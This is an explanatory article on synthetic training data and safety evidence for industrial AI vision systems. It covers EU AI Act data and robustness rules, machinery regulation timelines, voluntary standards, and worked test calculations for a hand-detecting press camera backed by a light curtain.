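Engineers can check whether the synthetic data are at fault by running a second model, trained only on real data, on the same parts without letting it control the line. Inspectors then examine the parts on which the models disagree. If the second model is right about 40 of 60 such parts, two equally good models would produce a split this uneven only about 1% of the time. Defects that both models miss remain hidden, which is another reason to keep the random audits.

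To roll back a model, the plant needs the last version that passed its tests, that version's threshold and image settings, and a rollback trigger agreed in advance. Engineers should first test the old model on recent parts with checked labels, because it may do even worse than the faulty one if a supplier has changed the material. They also have to remove the suspect synthetic data from the training archive, or the next retraining will bring the fault back. Some parts that the faulty model passed may still be in the warehouse. Running the restored model on their stored photographs can help inspectors decide which to check first.

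## What safety standards and laws require of training data

When an AI system protects people, its manufacturer must show that the whole machine is safe enough even when the AI makes a mistake. Good test results alone are not sufficient. Engineers have long shown this kind of safety for equipment without AI. European law now extends the approach to training data, although most of the new duties have not yet taken effect.

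### From a hazard to a permitted failure rate

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its control system reacting correctly, for example by stopping a press when someone opens the guard. Engineers list the hazards and estimate each risk from the severity and likelihood of harm. If they can't design a risk away, they add a safety function to reduce it. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase the risk. Greater risks require more reliable safety functions.

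ISO 13849-1, a widely used machinery standard, defines five performance levels for this reliability. Level d, a common requirement for industrial robots, allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours (about 114 years) of continuous use. As evidence, manufacturers provide component failure rates, an analysis of what happens when each component fails, and test results.

That limit covers hardware that breaks at random. For design mistakes, including software bugs, the standards mainly prescribe how engineers develop and check the system. A model that fails to detect a black glove fits neither category well, because nothing has broken and the program runs as written.

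For a sense of scale, suppose hands enter a danger zone ten times an hour and a model misses 1% of them. The model would miss one hand every ten hours, which is 100,000 times the rate that level d allows for hardware. To match the hardware rate, it could miss only one hand in ten million. Demonstrating that would take about 30 million independent test cases without a single miss.

Average accuracy also doesn't show whether errors occur together. Suppose a model recognises the hand in 99% of images, and the camera takes five images of each approaching hand. If the errors are independent, the model misses the hand in all five images once in ten billion approaches. If it instead misses every hand in one type of glove and no others, and 1% of hands wear that glove, it misses all five once in a hundred approaches.

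### What the AI Act asks of data and robustness

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets data rules for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, and the European Commission's *Article 10* page gives their current text. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. They must also reflect the setting in which the system will operate. A bakery camera therefore needs images with flour in the air, and a machine-shop camera needs images with oil mist.

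Developers must document where the data came from, how they prepared and labelled them, and what they assume the data represent. They must also look for gaps and decide how to fill them. For simulated hands, this means recording which skin tones, gloves and movements the simulator can and can't produce.

A combination of data sets can provide the required qualities. A simulated set without gloves can be acceptable if real photographs include them, but if a glove is missing from both, the size of the simulated set does not make up for it.

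Article 10 does not mention synthetic data by name. Article 4a mentions synthetic data in a privacy rule, which lets developers use sensitive personal data to look for bias only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be adequate. Article 4a does not address whether synthetic data are realistic enough to train on.

The European Commission's *Article 15* page covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Manufacturers must declare their system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. The system must perform consistently throughout its life. It must also cope as well as possible with faults and changes in its surroundings, and manufacturers can use backups or fail-safe plans to help it do so. Finck (2025) and her co-authors read these provisions as requiring resilience against anything that disrupts performance, and identify legal shortcomings in them.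 Article 15 doesn't specify which measure of accuracy to declare, so a manufacturer could choose an average that hides poor recall on gloves.

Article 15 also requires developers to reduce feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs, but only in systems that continue to learn after sale. This clearly covers a camera that updates itself every night, but it is less clear whether it covers one that engineers retrain once a year on its own labels. Article 10 applies whether or not a system learns continuously. It requires developers to examine their data for biases likely to affect health and safety, especially where outputs influence future inputs.

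### Which industrial systems are high-risk

AI in a product is high-risk only if certain EU product laws cover the product and require an outside body to assess it, and the AI is either a safety component of the product or the product itself. These laws cover machinery, lifts, pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres, among other things.

A safety component is one intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure would endanger them. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, excludes systems used solely for purposes such as convenience, performance or quality control unrelated to safety. The camera that inspects the print on shavers is therefore not a safety component. A camera that inspects brake discs for cracks is harder to classify, because a missed crack could endanger drivers but the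 camera is part of the production line, not the car.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples of safety components, including a vision system that stops a robot when it detects a person, a gas monitor that can trigger a shutdown, and systems that detect worn parts if failing to replace those parts could injure someone. A monitor for a crane's slewing bearing could therefore qualify as a safety component, while the same software on a small ventilation fan probably would not. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

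For machinery, the condition about outside assessment depends on two lists in the Machinery Regulation. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, six categories always need an outside assessor. One is safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The certification company Intertek (2025) notes that the Regulation does not define this phrase. It could cover only models that keep learning in use, or also the far more common models whose parameters are fixed before sale.

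This question may not affect whether a hand-detection camera is high-risk. The other list includes protective devices that detect people. Manufacturers can assess these devices themselves if they follow harmonised standards, which are European standards that the Commission has recognised for this purpose. The draft guidelines still treat products on both lists as high-risk. The classification is less clear for a camera that a manufacturer builds into its own machine and does not sell separately.

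### How the Omnibus changed the rules for machinery

The Omnibus moved machinery to Section B of the AI Act's list of product laws. Most of the Act, including Articles 10 and 15, does not apply directly to products in that section. The French occupational safety organisation EUROGIP explains in its publication *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* that manufacturers should in principle no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

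The data requirements are due to be reintroduced through machinery law. The Commission must add to the Machinery Regulation health and safety requirements that reflect the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including Articles 10 and 15, and give a consistent level of protection. It must also carry over the Act's rules on quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents.

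| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the older Machinery Directive |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules apply to listed uses of AI, such as safety components in electricity, gas and water supply |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules apply directly to AI in products such as lifts and pressure equipment; the new AI requirements for machinery must apply by now |

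The first date comes from ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, the second from a guide by the safety equipment maker Pilz (2023), and the other two from the Omnibus itself. Under the AI Act, a type of system already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. It is uncertain whether retraining on new data alone would count as such a change.

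A manufacturer that sells a hand-detection camera in early 2027 must therefore meet the Machinery Regulation's safety requirements, but not yet the AI Act's detailed rules on training data. It still cannot ignore the data. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards until harmonised ones exist, and to consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability.

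Once harmonised standards for the AI Act are available, machinery manufacturers can also use them. Until the machinery law has its own standards for AI, AI that complies with the AI Act standards will be presumed to meet the corresponding machinery requirements.

### Voluntary standards and guidance

The international bodies ISO and IEC publish the main technical documents on AI and functional safety. These documents, including those that set requirements, are voluntary unless a contract or law makes them mandatory. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024, contains no requirements. It describes three ways to combine AI and safety functions: AI can perform the safety function, a conventional safety function can protect people from equipment that AI controls, or engineers can use AI to design a safety function. ISO and IEC started the TS 22440 project to develop requirements from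 this work.

The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers measures, management and processes for the quality of machine learning data. Its quality characteristics include representativeness and balance, which can conflict. For example, a training set balanced between images with and without hands does not represent conditions at a machine where hands rarely appear. Developers therefore need to record which property they wanted and why.

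For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers harm from an AI component's inadequate outputs as well as from faults. This includes the case of the overlooked glove, which traditional hardware failure rates don't count. The standard treats a data set much like a component, with its own safety analysis, requirements, verification and maintenance. A developer following this approach would start with the situations that could cause an accident, then decide which real or simulated data are needed to cover them.

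NIST AI 600-1, a voluntary 2024 guide to generative AI from the US standards institute NIST, mentions model collapse by name. It suggests that developers assess the proportion of synthetic training data and check that the data are not too uniform or too dependent on generative AI. This advice applies directly to a plant that retrains its defect generator, but less so to a hand detector trained on a fixed simulator.

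Aviation takes a similar approach to coverage. In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants to define the conditions in which a model will operate and to show that the data represent those conditions. The paper is guidance, but the Omnibus requires the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts certain aviation rules on AI safety components.

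Neither Article 10 nor Article 15 sets a numerical limit on synthetic data, and the Omnibus did not add one. NIST AI 600-1 recommends that developers assess the proportion of synthetic data but gives no maximum, and EASA's approach depends on coverage of the operating conditions instead of a fixed share. ISO's public summaries of the documents above do not mention a limit. A single limit would be hard to justify, because a detector could improve with 80% simulated images if they add missing hand positions, while even 10% could harm it if they all show hands in the wrong place.

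### Evidence for a camera that detects hands

Suppose a manufacturer sells a camera that stops a press when a hand enters the danger zone, and that it trained the camera on photographs and simulated hands. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, missed hands, false alarms, drift and late reactions can all count as failures. A late reaction can be as dangerous as a miss because the press needs time to stop.

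Engineers often calculate how far from the hazard a sensor has to detect a hand as

S = K·T + C,

where K is the speed of the hand, T is the total time for detection and stopping, and C allows for how far the hand can reach before the sensor responds. At 2 m/s and a total time of 0.2 seconds, K·T is 0.4 m. If the camera takes 20 images a second and the model misses the first three images of a gloved hand, the machine stops 0.15 seconds later. The hand travels another 0.3 m in that time.

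The manufacturer should therefore count the approaches in which the press stops in time, not the images in which the model recognises a hand. The table lists the evidence the manufacturer would need and the AI Act provision each item relates to. For machinery, these provisions will apply through the Commission's new requirements.

| Subject | Evidence | Related provision |
|---|---|---|
| Gloves | Tests with every type used at the plant, including wet, dirty and torn ones | Article 10, representative data |
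| Lighting | Tests in daylight and at night, with glare, a failed lamp and a dirty lens | Article 10, setting of use |
| Occlusion | Tests with hands partly hidden by tools, sleeves or workpieces, down to a single fingertip | Article 10, data gaps |
| Data origin | Simulator version and settings, source of the hand models, and a record of which images are real | Article 10, origin and preparation |
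| Real-world recall | Share of real approaches detected in time, for each condition | Article 15, declared accuracy |
| Retraining | A frozen version, a record of who labelled new images, and a repeat of the safety tests before each update | Articles 10 and 15, feedback loops |

Testing the press's camera on real hands is much easier than collecting data on real turbine failures. Engineers can disable the press, ask people to reach towards it and record when the camera would have stopped it. They can then test the complete stopping process with an artificial hand.

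Four types of glove, three lighting conditions and three degrees of occlusion give 36 combinations. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1% in each combination, the manufacturer needs 299 approaches per combination without a miss, or 10,764 in total. At ten seconds each, these would take about 30 hours, which is a reasonable amount of work. The approaches must be independent, so they should involve many people instead of one technician repeating the same movement. Even so, a 1% miss rate is far too high for a camera that is the only protection.

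To choose further tests, engineers can simulate thousands of finger positions, identify those the model detects late, and repeat them with real hands.

An update can invalidate this evidence even if the average score improves. Under the Machinery Regulation, a change after sale is a substantial modification only if the manufacturer did not plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires certain additional protective measures. Retraining may fall outside this definition, for example because the manufacturer planned it. The engineers would still have good reason to repeat the tests, because the new model may miss a glove that the old one detected.

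### Limiting the harm of a missed hand

An independent safeguard can stop the press when the camera misses a hand. A light curtain, for example, sends a row of light beams across the opening and triggers a stop when something blocks one. It doesn't have to recognise a hand, so it still works with an unfamiliar glove, as long as the glove blocks a beam.

Suppose, for illustration, that hands enter the danger zone 2,500 times a year, the camera misses 1% of these entries, and the light curtain fails once in 100,000 entries.

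| Protection | Expected unprotected entries |
|---|---|
| Camera alone | 25 a year |
| Light curtain alone | One in 40 years |
| Both, with independent failures | One in 4,000 years |
| Both, with a shared stop relay that fails once in a million entries | About one in 360 years |

The light curtain provides most of the protection. Sharing a relay removes much of the benefit of having two systems, so each should have its own way of stopping the press where possible. A second camera trained on the same simulated hands would be a poor substitute for the light curtain, because both cameras would probably miss the same glove.

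The manufacturer could also use the camera only to slow the press before a worker reaches the light curtain, which avoids unnecessary full stops. If the light curtain provides all the required protection by itself, it would stop the press before an injury even when the camera misses a hand. The manufacturer could then reasonably argue that the camera is not a safety component, provided that a camera failure cannot interfere with the light curtain and the manufacturer does not present the camera as protection. The argument fails if engineers move the light curtain closer to the press because they expect the camera to slow the press down.

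The light curtain can also help improve the camera. Each time the curtain stops the press before the camera reacts, the system can save the images for a person to check. Some will show a falling workpiece, but others will show real hands that the model missed. Because the light curtain selects these images independently of the model, they can show types of glove missing from both the simulator and the camera's own labels.
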